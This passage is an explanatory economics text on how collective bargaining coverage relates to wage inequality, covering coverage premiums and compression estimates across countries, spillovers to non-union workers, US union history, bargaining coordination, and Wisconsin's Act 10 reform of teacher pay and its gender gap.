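3. Among covered workers, they fitted a straight line relating actual log wages to these predictions.

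The line has the form

covered log wage = β + (1 − κ) × predicted uncovered log wage

Both wages are log differences from the 25th percentile of predicted pay, so the coverage premium β applies to a worker at that percentile rather than the average worker. The compression coefficient κ is the share of a predicted pay gap that coverage removes. If κ is 0, coverage raises everyone's pay by the same percentage, and if κ is 1, education, experience and gender make no difference to covered pay.

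For the United States, β is 0.232, so a covered worker at the 25th percentile earns about 26% more than a similar uncovered worker. The estimate of κ is 0.210, so coverage removes about a fifth of the predicted gap between any two workers. For Germany, β is 0.158 and κ is only 0.024. The table below applies these estimates to three invented workers, assuming that the 25th percentile of predicted pay is 20 an hour.

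| Predicted pay without coverage | Pay with coverage, US estimates | Pay with coverage, German estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.2 | 23.4 |
| 30 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| 60 | 60.1 | 68.4 |

Without coverage, the best-paid of the three earns 3 times as much as the worst-paid. Coverage cuts this ratio to 2.4 with the American estimates and 2.9 with the German ones.

Jäger and colleagues give the average κ across countries as 0.13, although the 26 estimates in their table average about 0.09. Nineteen of the estimates are positive, two round to 0.00 and five are negative. So coverage usually goes with compression of this kind, but it typically removes only about a tenth of a predicted pay gap. The American estimate is one of the higher ones.

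### Why the German estimate is so low

An earlier paper, *Wage Distributions by Wage-Setting Regime* (Gerlach and Stephan, 2005), found clear wage compression in Germany. It studied more than 20,000 manual workers in 1990 and again in 1995, at manufacturing plants with at least 100 employees in the state of Lower Saxony. It compared standard deviations of log wages (the square roots of the variances).

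| Standard deviation of log wages, 1995 | Sectoral agreement | Firm-level agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Within plants | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Between plants | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Pay varied least under sectoral agreements, both within and between plants. In 1990 firm-level agreements compressed pay within plants almost as much as sectoral ones did, but left larger differences between plants, as one would expect if each firm negotiates its own general pay level. By 1995 that gap between the two kinds of agreement had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

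Gerlach and Stephan also calculated how pay would vary at plants without an agreement if those plants rewarded experience, job grade and other characteristics as plants with sectoral agreements did. The standard deviation of pay predicted from these characteristics would have been 18% lower in 1990 and 26% lower in 1995. These figures correspond roughly to κ values of 0.18 and 0.26, many times the 0.024 that Jäger and colleagues found for 2018.

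Gerlach and Stephan included job grades when predicting pay, while Jäger and colleagues used only gender, education and experience. Agreements set pay for each grade directly, so Gerlach and Stephan's figures include compression between grades. They also looked only at manual workers in manufacturing, where German unions are strongest. German agreements may also have become looser in the decades between the two studies, as more of them included opening clauses.

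The European data also misclassify some workers, because they count everyone at a workplace as covered if an agreement applies to most of its employees. Jäger and colleagues note that this includes highly paid German staff whom agreements exempt. Pay under agreements therefore looks less compressed than it is. The American survey records coverage for each worker individually, so it largely avoids this error. The true difference between the two countries is probably smaller than the figures of 0.210 and 0.024 suggest.

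Differences between industries do not seem to explain the low German figure. When Jäger and colleagues compared covered workers within the same industry and region, κ stayed at 0.024 and β fell to 0.118. A similar check for the United States, using firm size, industry and state, left κ at 0.210 and lowered β only to 0.212.

### The effect on total variance

Putting β and κ into the earlier formula for total variance gives the net effect of coverage. If coverage is equally common at all levels of predicted pay, the change in the variance of predicted log wages is

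change in variance = C(1 − C)β² − C(1 − (1 − κ)²)V

C is the share of workers who are covered, and V is the variance of predicted log wages without coverage. The β² term is the contribution of the gap between covered and uncovered workers, and the κ term is the compression among covered workers. Coverage shrinks each pay gap among covered workers to 1 − κ of its original size. Because variance depends on squared gaps, the variance among them shrinks to (1 − κ)² of its original value.

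In the United States, C is 0.09 and V is 0.13. The premium adds 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.232² = 0.0044 to the variance. Compression removes 0.09 × (1 − 0.79²) × 0.13 = 0.0044, so the two cancel almost exactly.

| | Coverage | Added by the premium | Removed by compression | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, actual | 9% | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |
| United States, hypothetical | 50% | 0.0135 | 0.0244 | −0.0110 |
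| United States, hypothetical | 100% | 0 | 0.0489 | −0.0489 |
| Germany, actual | 28% | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | +0.0038 |
| Germany, hypothetical | 100% | 0 | 0.0043 | −0.0043 |

With full coverage, there are no uncovered workers to earn less than covered ones, so the premium disappears and only compression affects the variance. The American variance then falls from 0.13 to about 0.08, and the fuller calculation by Jäger and colleagues gives the same result. In Germany, κ is so small that the premium raises the variance by more than compression lowers it at the current level of coverage, and even full coverage would make little difference.

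The exact cancellation at 9% is partly a coincidence. The formula should use the average premium, but β (0.232) is the premium at the 25th percentile. In the American model, full coverage raises average log pay by about 0.18 compared with no coverage. With 0.18 in place of 0.232, the premium adds only 0.0027 to the variance, and coverage lowers the variance by 0.0017 on net. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with a variance of 0.13.

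The formula also leaves out most of the inequality in wages. The variance of actual American wages in the sample is 0.43, more than three times the variance of predicted wages. The two-equation model assumes that coverage does not affect the rest of the variance, which comes from pay differences between people with the same gender, education and experience. Reweighting includes these differences and gives a variance of 0.44 with no coverage and 0.33 with full coverage, so covered pay is also more even in ways that the three characteristics do not capture.

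The full-coverage figures are best read as a description of how pay under union contracts differs from other pay. They would be unreliable as a forecast because they extrapolate from 9% of workers to everyone. Jäger and colleagues also ignore how employers might respond, for example by hiring fewer people or closing.

### Whether the best paid lose

The premium shrinks as predicted pay rises and reaches zero where predicted log pay is β/κ above the 25th percentile. For the United States that is 0.232/0.210 = 1.10, or about three times the pay at the 25th percentile, which is why the worker on 60 an hour in the earlier table gains almost nothing. This point is at the 98th percentile of predicted pay in the United States and the 95th in Bulgaria. No worker in the German data has predicted pay high enough to reach it, and the same is true in the United States once the model allows for spillovers.

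By this measure, most well-paid workers lose only relative to others. Their pay under coverage is higher than their predicted pay without it, but by a smaller percentage than for lower-paid workers. The equal split of the gain in the earlier example had the same effect, raising Ana's pay by 22% and Carla's by 6%.

The result is less informative about exceptional individuals. A programmer who could earn twice as much as others with her education and experience may be only in the middle of the predicted distribution. A standard rate could cost her a great deal, while the fitted line would show only that programmers with her background gain on average. Managers, who include many of the highest earners, are not in the sample.

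Reweighting, which ranks people by their actual pay, gives a less favourable result for those at the top. Full coverage lowers the American 90/50 ratio from 2.49 to 2.06, a fall of 0.19 in logs, while average log pay rises by 0.17. If the median rises by a similar amount or slightly more, pay at the 90th percentile would change little. Some people above that point would then probably earn less in absolute terms, although the two distributions do not show who.

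### Whether the lowest paid gain most

When κ is positive, workers with low predicted pay get the largest percentage gains. This seems to confirm that unions help the weakest most, but the reweighted results complicate that interpretation.

| | 90/50, no coverage | 90/50, actual | 90/50, full coverage | 50/10, no coverage | 50/10, actual | 50/10, full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.58 | 2.49 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
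| Canada | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| Germany | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.73 | 1.83 |

In the United States, full coverage brings the 90th percentile much closer to the median but barely changes the distance between the median and the 10th percentile, so people near the bottom gain about the same percentage as people in the middle. In Germany, people near the bottom gain less than people in the middle, and the ratio of median to 10th-percentile pay rises from 1.73 to 1.83. Their pay probably still rises, because average pay increases by 0.10 log points while the 10th percentile falls only about 0.06 log points further behind the median.

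Results at the bottom are similarly mixed in the other countries that Jäger and colleagues studied. Going from no coverage to full coverage lowers the 50/10 ratio in 11 of the 26 countries, raises it in 12 and leaves it unchanged in three. It lowers the 90/50 ratio in 24 countries, all but Greece and Norway. These comparisons are therefore much better evidence that collective agreements hold down wages at the top relative to the middle than that they raise wages at the bottom relative to the middle.

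The conflict with κ arises because κ is based on predicted pay, while the 10th percentile is based on actual pay. Gender, education and experience explain only 27% of the variation in pay among uncovered American workers. For example, a 45-year-old graduate who works in a shop for a very low wage has high predicted pay, so he counts as one of the better off when κ is calculated.

In the two-equation model, full coverage cuts the American 50/10 ratio of predicted wages from 1.58 to 1.42. Since the ratio of actual wages hardly moves, coverage probably does little to narrow pay differences among low-paid workers with similar characteristics, and may even widen them. One reason could be that agreements differ between industries. If a strong union wins 25 an hour for production workers and a weak one wins 13 for shop assistants, coverage may raise the median more than the 10th percentile. A legal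 minimum wage could have a similar effect, because it already raises the lowest uncovered wages, leaving less for an agreement to add.

The German result also depends on the method. In the two-equation model, full coverage lowers the German 50/10 ratio from 1.52 to 1.43 and raises the 90/50 ratio from 1.50 to 1.54. Reweighting gives the opposite pattern. It is more reliable here because it uses actual wages, but the changes are small and the two methods disagree, so the evidence about who gains in Germany is weak.

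### Selection by firms

Firms with union contracts may have paid well before they signed them. Large firms, for instance, are more likely to have a union, and they also tend to pay more even without one. Researchers can study this with data that link workers to their employers over several years. They can use job changes to separate the part of pay that moves with the worker from the part that depends on the employer.

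According to Jäger and colleagues, *Why Do Union Jobs Pay More?* (Beauregard, Lemieux, Messacar and Saggio, 2024) found that Canadian firms with a union paid about 15% more than firms without one, and that 40% of this premium arose because more productive firms were more likely to have a union. That leaves a premium of about 9% for other causes, including the union itself.

They also found that the personal part of pay made less difference in union jobs. If one worker typically earns 20% more than another at the same employer, the gap between them would be smaller in a union job. This is stronger evidence of compression than a κ based on education and experience, because the personal part includes abilities that surveys do not record. It is also consistent with the Canadian κ of 0.21 that Jäger and colleagues estimated from ordinary survey data. The method assumes that people do not choose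 employers to whom they are unusually valuable, though some surely do.

If selection by firms accounted for 40% of the American premium too, β would fall from 0.232 to about 0.14. The premium would then add only 0.0016 to the variance at 9% coverage, and compression would clearly outweigh it. Correcting for selection lowers the estimate of how much unions raise pay, and can therefore raise the estimate of how much they reduce inequality.

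### What selection leaves unsettled

Selection can bias κ in either direction. κ is too high if the most able graduates avoid union jobs, because covered graduates then earn less than predicted even if the union does not affect their pay. It is also too high if employers use high union wages to pick the best applicants without a degree. It is too low if union jobs attract unusually able graduates. Card's results for the United States suggest that upward bias is more likely there, and the method of Jäger and colleagues does not correct for it. The American κ of 0.210 may therefore overstate how much unions compress wages.

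The comparison can be unreliable in countries where nearly all workers are covered. Only 4% of the Finnish sample is uncovered, and 32% of those workers have a postgraduate degree, compared with 13% of covered workers. The model adjusts for education, but uncovered workers probably differ in other ways too. The Greek predictions are based on only 726 uncovered workers. Estimated premiums are negative in Denmark, Finland, Greece and Sweden, where 86% to 96% of workers in the sample are covered. Agreements there are unlikely to lower the pay of a worker at the 25th percentile, and a more likely explanation is that the few uncovered workers would earn more anyway.

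Gerlach and Stephan tried to correct for selection and found almost no change in their results. This is only mildly reassuring, because separating selection from the effect of an agreement requires a variable that influences which kind of firm a worker joins but not the worker's pay. They had no such variable, so the correction depended largely on statistical assumptions about how workers end up under one arrangement or another.

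Wage compression among covered workers is well established for the United States and Canada, where studies using different methods have found it. It is less certain how much of the compression collective agreements cause. A better answer requires cases in which coverage changed for reasons unrelated to the workers and firms involved.

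## Comparisons across countries and decades

Comparing covered workers with uncovered ones in the same country misses any effect that unions have on the uncovered. Comparing whole countries, or one country in different decades, avoids this problem because a country's total inequality includes any effect unions have on anyone's pay. But countries and decades also differ in many other ways.

Jäger and colleagues plotted the variance of log wages against collective bargaining coverage for the 26 countries in their data. Wages clearly varied less where coverage was higher. The variance is 0.43 in the United States, where coverage in this sample is 9%, and 0.21 in Germany, where it is 28%.

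### Removing coverage from each country

The obvious explanation is that collective agreements narrow the pay of the workers they cover, and that this matters more where they cover more people. To test it, Jäger and colleagues used reweighting to estimate how much wages would vary in each country if covered workers earned what similar uncovered workers earn. If the explanation is right, removing coverage should make wage variance more similar across countries. In the earlier invented example, it would raise the variance to 0.30 in both countries, from 0.15 in the one with 98% coverage and from 0.28 in the one with 12%.

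In the real data, the difference between countries hardly changed when coverage was removed. The estimated variance without coverage is close to the actual variance, and it is still lower in countries where coverage is high. For example, the actual American variance is 0.22 higher than the German one. With no coverage in either country, the American variance would rise to 0.44 and the German one would fall to 0.20, a gap of 0.24.

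This is surprising because coverage does compress pay in most of these countries. But the compression coefficient κ is usually small and no larger where coverage is high, so the effect on covered workers is too weak to explain such large differences between countries. The countries differ instead in the pay of uncovered workers, which is already more equal where coverage is high.

There are three possible explanations. Agreements may strongly affect the pay of workers they do not cover, so removing the direct effect leaves most of their influence. Something else, such as political parties, education or the welfare state, may produce both high coverage and equal pay. Or the reweighting may not correct properly for selection, in which case the pay of uncovered workers is a poor guide to what covered workers would earn without an agreement.

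### How agreements reach uncovered workers

An employer without a union may raise pay to keep one out. Economists call this a threat effect. Suppose a non-union warehouse pays its packers 14 an hour and its mechanics 24, while a unionised warehouse nearby pays 18 and 25. The packers have much more to gain from a union than the mechanics do. If the employer raises the packers' pay to 17 and leaves the mechanics' at 24, it removes most of the reason to organise and also narrows the spread of pay.

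Competition for workers can have a similar effect even where a union is unlikely to form. Under the Nash formula, a worker who produces 100, with an outside option of 50 and bargaining power of 0.4, earns 70. If a nearby covered firm starts offering such workers 60, their outside option rises to 60 and their current employer must pay 76. Jäger and colleagues cite Ihsaan Bassier's research on South Africa, which used workers' moves to trace links between firms and found that collectively agreed increases also raised wages at uncovered firms.

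Unions may also change what people regard as fair pay. Western and Rosenfeld (2011), in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, argue that American unions once supported a "moral economy", shared norms about fair distribution that laws and customs put into practice. Unions criticised executives' pay in public, lobbied for higher minimum wages and sat on government boards that set pay guidelines. In 1948 General Motors and the car workers' union agreed on annual rises of 2% plus inflation, and wages across manufacturing broadly followed that formula until 1980.

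Some of the best evidence for norms comes from a survey of large non-union companies that Foulkes published in 1980. Western and Rosenfeld report that these companies followed union contracts closely even in industries with few unions, where the threat of unionization was remote. A desire to keep unions out does not easily explain this, although competition for workers could also have led the companies to watch what other firms paid.

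Spillovers can also lower non-union pay when workers whom unionised firms do not hire compete for jobs elsewhere. Western and Rosenfeld note that studies tend to find higher non-union wages in highly unionised industries and areas, so the upward effects seem to outweigh the downward ones in the United States.

### Why spillovers are hard to estimate

Spillovers can hide the effect of unions in comparisons of covered and uncovered workers. Suppose a covered worker earns 25 and a similar uncovered worker would earn 20 if there were no unions. If the threat of a union raises the uncovered worker's pay to 24, the coverage premium appears to be about 4%, even though the union raised the covered worker's pay by 25%. Similarly, if uncovered firms copy the union's pay scale, the spread of pay will look about the same in both groups, even though the union narrowed it in both.

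Jäger and colleagues measured spillovers directly by comparing the wages of uncovered workers in labour markets with different levels of coverage. In Germany, for example, they defined a labour market as one industry in one region. In most countries uncovered workers earned more where coverage was higher, but the estimates varied widely and were close to zero or negative in high-coverage countries. Selection likely explains these low estimates. If agreements cover 95% of an industry, the few firms outside them may be unusually weak and pay badly anyway, which can hide a positive spillover.

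As an alternative, Jäger and colleagues assumed the same spillover in every country, with uncovered workers' log pay 0.25 higher in a fully covered labour market than in one with no coverage. This assumption changes the estimated premiums considerably. It removes the tendency for the premium β to be lower in countries with more coverage, which would be odd if coverage reflected union strength. But the assumed spillover did not help to explain why wages vary less in high-coverage countries.

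That result does not rule out spillovers as the explanation. The assumed spillover raises every uncovered worker's pay in a labour market by the same percentage, so it cannot narrow pay differences within that market. This assumption leaves out employers who raise only the lowest wages to avoid a union, and norms that affect pay across a whole country.

### Non-union pay in the United States

Western and Rosenfeld examined whether unions affect the spread of non-union pay as well as its level. They studied full-time private-sector workers between 1973 and 2007, when union membership fell from 34% to 8% among men and from 16% to 6% among women. The variance of log hourly wages rose from 0.25 to 0.35 for men and from 0.20 to 0.30 for women. They divided the labour market into 72 parts, each covering one industry in one of four regions, and found that non-union wages were higher and more equal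 in the parts with more union members.

They then estimated how much less inequality would have grown if union membership had stayed at its 1973 level. When they counted only the pay of union members, the decline of unions accounted for a fifth of the rise in inequality among men and none of it among women. When they also included the relationship between unionisation and non-union pay, it accounted for a third among men and a fifth among women. The one-third share for men matched the contribution of growing pay differences between education levels.

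Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, reached a similar conclusion for 1979 to 2017. Including threat effects doubled their estimate of how much union decline contributed to the rise in male wage inequality.

These estimates could still include the effects of other changes. Computers, for example, may have raised the pay of skilled workers and also weakened unions in the same industries. Western and Rosenfeld controlled for education, but not for all the lasting differences between industries, because that would have left almost no variation in unionisation to study. They present their results as a description of how inequality moved with unionisation, and warn that a causal interpretation is probably implausible. They also cannot separate the effects of threats from those of norms, because they use the local unionisation rate to represent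 both.

### American unions since 1936

The main American labour force survey did not include a question on union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, therefore used opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, which often asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses. The early polls included too many well-off people and too few Southerners, especially Black Southerners, so the researchers reweighted the answers to match the census. The polls recorded family income rather than individual wages.

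Between 11% and 15% of households had a union member in the late 1930s. The share roughly doubled during the Second World War and peaked in the early 1950s. Union households were then much less educated than others. Around 1960, each additional year of schooling made a person about 5 percentage points less likely to live in a union household, but by 2000 education made no difference. White people were more likely than others to live in a union household before the war, but about 10 percentage points less likely in the 1960s.

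Throughout the period, union households had incomes 10% to 20% higher than similar non-union households. The gain shrank by about 4 percentage points with each additional year of schooling. At their peak, unions therefore gave the largest gains to people who would otherwise have had low incomes, who were also the most likely to join.

Farber and colleagues used reweighting to estimate the direct effect of unions on their own members' households. This effect lowered the Gini coefficient of family income by at most 0.025. Between 1936 and 1968, it accounted for 80% of the narrowing between the 10th percentile and the median, but only 18% of the narrowing between the median and the 90th percentile. By contrast, in the American wage data for 2018, coverage mostly held down the top relative to the middle. The two results are not strictly comparable, because family income also depends on how many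 people in a household work. Still, a union that recruits many poorly educated workers can be expected to do more for the bottom half of the distribution.

To estimate the overall effect, Farber and colleagues compared the Gini coefficient with union density, the share of workers who belong to unions, from year to year, controlling for long-run trends and the share of workers with a college education. A ten-point rise in density was associated with a Gini coefficient about 0.03 lower. The direct effect on union households accounted for only about 0.005 of that drop. Taken literally, these estimates imply that five-sixths of the effect came through something other than the incomes of union households.

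The true ratio is probably less extreme. The estimate of the direct effect may be too low, because the polls recorded income only in broad bands and the calculation did not account for occupation or industry. Farber and colleagues regard their national year-to-year estimates as an upper limit, since many other things changed along with union density. If the Gini coefficient fell by 0.03 for every ten-point rise in density, the 12-point rise between 1936 and 1968 would explain about two-thirds of its fall over that period. That seems too much, given that the period also included a world war, wage controls and a large expansion of education. When Farber and colleagues used Social Security data instead of surveys, a ten-point rise in density went with a fall of only about 0.015.

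Comparing states gives a smaller estimate still. Farber and colleagues examined whether inequality fell more in states where union membership rose more, after controlling for lasting differences between states and changes common to the whole country. A ten-point rise in the share of union households lowered a state's Gini coefficient by about 0.005, which is no more than the direct effect in the national data. Other national changes may have inflated the estimate of 0.03. But a comparison of states would also miss spillovers that affect the whole country through federal policy, national pay norms or companies that operate in many states.

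| Method | Share of the fall in the Gini coefficient explained, 1936–68 | Share of the rise explained, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on union households | 24% | 10% |
| National changes from year to year, using Social Security data | 35% | 21% |
| Comparison of states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

None of these methods shows that unions caused the changes. For better evidence, Farber and colleagues used two federal policies that affected some states more than others. The Wagner Act of 1935 protected the right to organise, and during the Second World War the government promoted unions at firms with defence contracts. Where these policies raised union density by ten percentage points, the richest tenth's share of income fell by 6.2 percentage points, or by 5.6 when Michigan, the most affected state, is excluded.

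War production could have reduced inequality without unions, for example by creating jobs for less skilled workers. The Korean War is a useful check on this because defence contracts went largely to the same states as in the Second World War, but the government did not require contractors to accept unions. This time, states with more contracts did not see a larger rise in union density or a larger fall in inequality. The public also did not seem especially sympathetic to workers after the Second World War, since people told Gallup in 1945 that labour had gained more than its fair share.

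This is fairly strong evidence that unions caused part of the fall in American inequality, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate of 6.2 points is about fifteen times the 0.4 points from the ordinary comparison of states, and it depends on only 47 states. Unions in those years organised giant employers such as General Motors and U.S. Steel, whose pay other firms may have followed. A similar rise in membership among small firms would probably have reduced inequality much less. Farber and colleagues advise extreme caution in applying the result to other periods.

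### Common causes and selection

The American history supports spillovers as one reason pay is more equal in high-coverage countries, but common causes may also matter. A country that often elects left-wing governments may both extend collective agreements to more firms and provide generous unemployment benefits. Those benefits improve the outside option of low-paid workers, so employers must offer them more even without a union. Pay among uncovered workers would then be relatively equal in high-coverage countries, as it would be if spillovers were strong.

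Differences in education seem a less promising explanation. If workers in high-coverage countries were more evenly educated, or earned less extra for their education, the pay predicted from gender, education and experience would vary less there. Jäger and colleagues found no such relationship. High-coverage and low-coverage countries differ mostly in how much pay varies among workers of the same gender, education and experience. However, the data divide education into only four levels, so they could miss differences in the quality of schooling.

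Researchers have tested the political explanations far less thoroughly, and these are hard to separate from the effect of unions. American unions supported the creation of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and states with more union members have higher minimum wages. If researchers adjust for such policies, their estimate leaves out whatever unions achieved through politics. Without the adjustment, they may credit unions with what a political party would have done anyway.

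Errors in correcting for selection are most likely to matter in countries such as Finland, where agreements cover almost everyone. If the few uncovered workers have unusually similar pay, the calculation will wrongly show that agreements barely affect inequality. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the gap between the United States and Germany also remains after removing the effect of coverage, and most workers in both samples are uncovered.

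Spillovers alone probably can't explain that gap either. Agreements that cover 28% of German workers would have to keep the variance of pay among the other 72% below half the variance in the United States. Common causes therefore probably account for a good part of the difference between these two countries, even if spillovers are important elsewhere.

### Level and coordination of bargaining

Countries with similar coverage can have very different bargaining systems. The OECD's *The role of collective bargaining systems for good labour market performance* gives the examples of Italy and the Nordic countries, and of Australia and Germany. It therefore also considers whether bargaining takes place at the firm or sector level, how freely firms can depart from sectoral terms, and how far negotiators coordinate their wage demands and offers.

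Wages vary least among workers under sectoral agreements, and more where firms set pay independently or there is no collective bargaining. The OECD found that this is partly because education, seniority and experience raise pay less for covered workers. But selection could explain some of the difference.

Coordination means that negotiators in different sectors or firms follow a common target. In the strongest form of coordination, a wage norm sets the maximum increase for every sector, usually at a level that exporting industries can afford. If every sector gets the same percentage rise, relative pay stays the same, so coordination does not necessarily reduce inequality.

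The main benefit of coordination seems to be more employment. The OECD found higher employment and lower unemployment in coordinated systems than in fully decentralised ones, including among women, young people and the low-skilled. Centralised systems without coordination fell in between. Employment matters when comparing inequality because wage statistics leave out people without jobs, so a system that prices the least skilled out of work could look more equal than one that keeps them employed at low wages.

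In an influential 1988 theory, Calmfors and Driffill predicted that sectoral bargaining would be the worst arrangement for employment. Sectoral unions would be strong enough to push up wages but too narrow to bear much of the resulting harm to the economy. A national union would bear more of that harm, and a union in a single firm would have too little power to cause it. The OECD reports that later studies gave this theory little support, and that coordination can make sectoral unions take the wider economy into account. However, productivity tends to grow more slowly where centralised systems cover many workers. The OECD did not find slower growth in coordinated systems that were not centralised.

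A few dozen countries are too few to test all these features at once. Even if 26 countries were independent, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.39 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Neighbours such as Sweden, Norway and Denmark share much of their history, so they provide less evidence than three independent countries would. If the same countries have high coverage, coordinated bargaining, strong left-wing parties and large welfare states, no statistical adjustment can reliably identify which of these makes pay more equal. Such comparisons can still provide evidence against a proposed cause. For example, removing the direct effect of coverage left the differences between countries almost unchanged.

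## Reforms and union elections as natural experiments

Suppose a teacher leaves a district with a union pay scale for one that negotiates with each teacher, and her pay rises by 10%. She probably moved because she expected to do well, so her raise is a poor guide to what her former colleagues would get. If a law instead abolishes the pay scale in her old district, the rules change for everyone there, including teachers who dislike negotiating and would never have moved. Economists call such a change a natural experiment if it reaches some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their pay prospects.

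Natural experiments can remove the selection problem that weakens comparisons of covered and uncovered workers, but governments rarely change one rule at a time. A law that restricts collective bargaining may also cut budgets and reduce union membership, so pay afterwards reflects all of these changes.

### Wisconsin's Act 10

Until 2011, public school districts in Wisconsin paid teachers according to schedules negotiated with local unions. A schedule was a table with "steps" for years of experience and "lanes" for academic qualifications. Two teachers in the same cell earned the same basic salary, however well they taught. In June 2011 the state legislature passed Act 10, which was meant to help close a projected budget deficit of $3.6 billion. Unions could now bargain only over base pay, and the law capped its growth at the rate of inflation. Districts could drop the schedule without the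 union's consent and negotiate with individual teachers.

*The Labor Market for Teachers Under Different Pay Schemes* (Biasi 2018) reports that the reform also required unions to win a new vote every year to keep representing teachers, and barred districts from deducting union dues from pay. Union membership in the state fell by nearly half within five years. Teachers, who had previously paid nothing towards their pensions or health insurance, began to pay 5.8% of their wages towards their pensions and 12.6% of their health insurance premiums. The state also cut its aid to schools.

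A simple comparison of pay before and after 2011 would mix up all these changes. In *Flexible Wages, Bargaining, and the Gender Gap*, Biasi and Sarsons (2022) used the fact that Act 10 left existing agreements in force until they expired. The expiry dates differed because districts had long negotiated on different calendars. According to the 2020 version of the paper, agreements expired in 2011 in 76% of districts, in 2012 in 18%, and in 2013 in 7%. The 2012 and 2013 groups included Madison and Milwaukee, so together they employed about half of all teachers.

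In 2012, a district whose agreement had ended in 2011 could set pay individually, but a district whose agreement ran until 2013 could not. Teachers in both paid the new pension contributions that year, and both districts had lost state aid. If a pay gap between men and women opened in the first district soon after 2011 and in the second only after 2013, pension contributions and budget cuts would be unlikely causes, because they came at the same time in both districts.

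This method is good but imperfect. About 100 districts chose to extend their agreements by a year or two, and that choice was not random. The results hardly changed, though, when Biasi and Sarsons ignored the extensions. They found expiry dates for only 211 of the 428 districts, though those 211 employed 78% of teachers, and they assumed that the other agreements ended in 2011. After 2013 no district was still bound by an old agreement, so the estimates for later years depend mainly on comparing women with men in the same districts.

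The staggered dates also cannot separate the effects of individual negotiation from those of the union's loss of control over the pay schedule, because both began when an agreement expired. The studies of Act 10 therefore measure the effect of giving employers discretion over pay that a union used to help set. Some teachers then negotiated, and others took what the district offered.

### Pay differences between similar teachers

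Biasi (2021), in the published version of *The Labor Market for Teachers under Different Pay Schemes*, used districts' 2015 employee handbooks to classify how they had used their new freedom. About half, which she called seniority-pay districts, still paid teachers by a schedule based only on seniority and education. The rest, which she called flexible-pay districts, had dropped the schedule or added rewards for performance.

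Green Bay and Racine are urban districts of almost equal size, but Green Bay adopted flexible pay while Racine kept its salary schedule. The table gives figures from Biasi's working paper for the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay among teachers with a master's degree.

| District and experience | 2008–11 | 2012–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Green Bay, 5–6 years | $5,962 | $13,127 |
| Green Bay, 11–12 years | $9,426 | $11,088 |
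| Racine, 5–6 years | $10,308 | $7,923 |
| Racine, 11–12 years | $11,205 | $10,739 |

The gap more than doubled among Green Bay's less experienced teachers, while in Racine it shrank, but Green Bay was an extreme case. For all districts, Biasi measured spread as the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles divided by their sum. Among teachers with the same experience and education, this measure rose by about 0.3 percentage points in flexible-pay districts relative to seniority-pay ones. At salaries of around $50,000, that widens the difference between the two percentiles by only about $300 a year. The increase was smaller still among teachers who had been in the district the year before, so part of it came from what districts offered new recruits.

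The old schedules had kept pay equal within each cell but guaranteed large differences between new and long-serving teachers, some of which Act 10 reduced. Education Next's *Wisconsin's Act 10, Flexible Pay, and the Impact on Teacher Labor Markets*, Biasi's 2023 overview of her own studies, reports that flexible pay lowered gross salaries by 7.5% among teachers old enough to retire. Their future pensions, which depended on final salaries, fell by 5.8%. So individual pay probably widened differences between teachers of equal seniority and narrowed differences between young and old, and the total spread could have moved either way. One would expect this pattern if unions with many long-serving members had negotiated schedules that favoured seniority, as Babcock and Engberg found in Pennsylvania.

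Many older teachers responded by retiring, and the share of eligible teachers who did so each year rose from 15% to 34%. Because the higher pension contributions and flexible pay started at different times in many districts, Biasi could estimate their effects separately. She attributed about 45% of the increase to the contributions, which cut take-home pay everywhere, and 55% to the fall in gross salaries and pensions that followed flexible pay. Estimating the effect of ending the salary schedules from the whole increase would therefore nearly double the result.

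### The gender gap

Before Act 10, men and women with the same experience, qualifications and teaching assignment earned the same. A gap opened once the old agreements expired, and Biasi and Sarsons (2020) estimate that five years later women earned about 1%, or $540 a year, less than comparable men. That is about one and a half times what a teacher used to gain from an extra year of seniority. Most of the gap came from higher pay for men. After adjusting for other influences on pay, men's salaries had risen by 0.7% since the year before expiry, while women's had fallen by 0.3%.

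The gap was 1.5% among teachers with six years' experience or less, and 0.7% among those with more than 21 years. Education Next projects that women would lose a full year's pay over a 35-year career if the gap persisted. This looks too high, since even a constant gap of 1.5% would add up to only about half a year's pay.

Surprisingly, women also fell behind in seniority-pay districts, which kept their schedules. After five years the gap was 1.2%, compared with 0.6% in flexible-pay districts, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Men in seniority-pay districts had obtained higher places on the schedule than women with the same experience. Before 2011 the union helped set pay and ruled out such individual adjustments, so the schedules seem to have kept men's and women's salaries equal only while someone other than the employer could insist on it.

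The gap also varied with the sex of district and school leaders. Superintendents manage districts and decide on pay, while principals manage schools and assess their teachers. Five years after expiry, the gap was over 0.8% in districts that had a male superintendent before the reform and indistinguishable from zero in those that had a female one. It was 0.7% under male principals, with no clear gap under female principals. In the published version, Biasi and Sarsons describe the gap as smaller, not absent, under female leaders. Districts do not choose their leaders at random, so those led by women may differ in other ways that affect pay.

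Biasi and Sarsons emailed a survey to 39,081 Wisconsin teachers in 2020 to find out whether women negotiated less, and received 3,156 replies, about 8%. Among respondents, 31% of men and 22% of women had negotiated their pay when they started their current job. After adjusting for district and personal characteristics, women who had negotiated were 8 percentage points less likely than men who had to report success. Among those who had not negotiated, women were 6.5 points more likely than men to say they felt uncomfortable doing so. Women were 19% less likely than men to expect to negotiate in future if their superintendent was male, but equally likely if the superintendent was female.

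This is moderately good evidence that negotiating explains part of the gap, but the response rate was low, and Biasi and Sarsons could not link the answers to salary records. If the whole 1% gap arose because eight more men than women in every hundred negotiated, each negotiation would have to raise pay by about 12%. That is a lot for districts where similar teachers usually earned similar amounts, so women's lower success rate probably contributed too.

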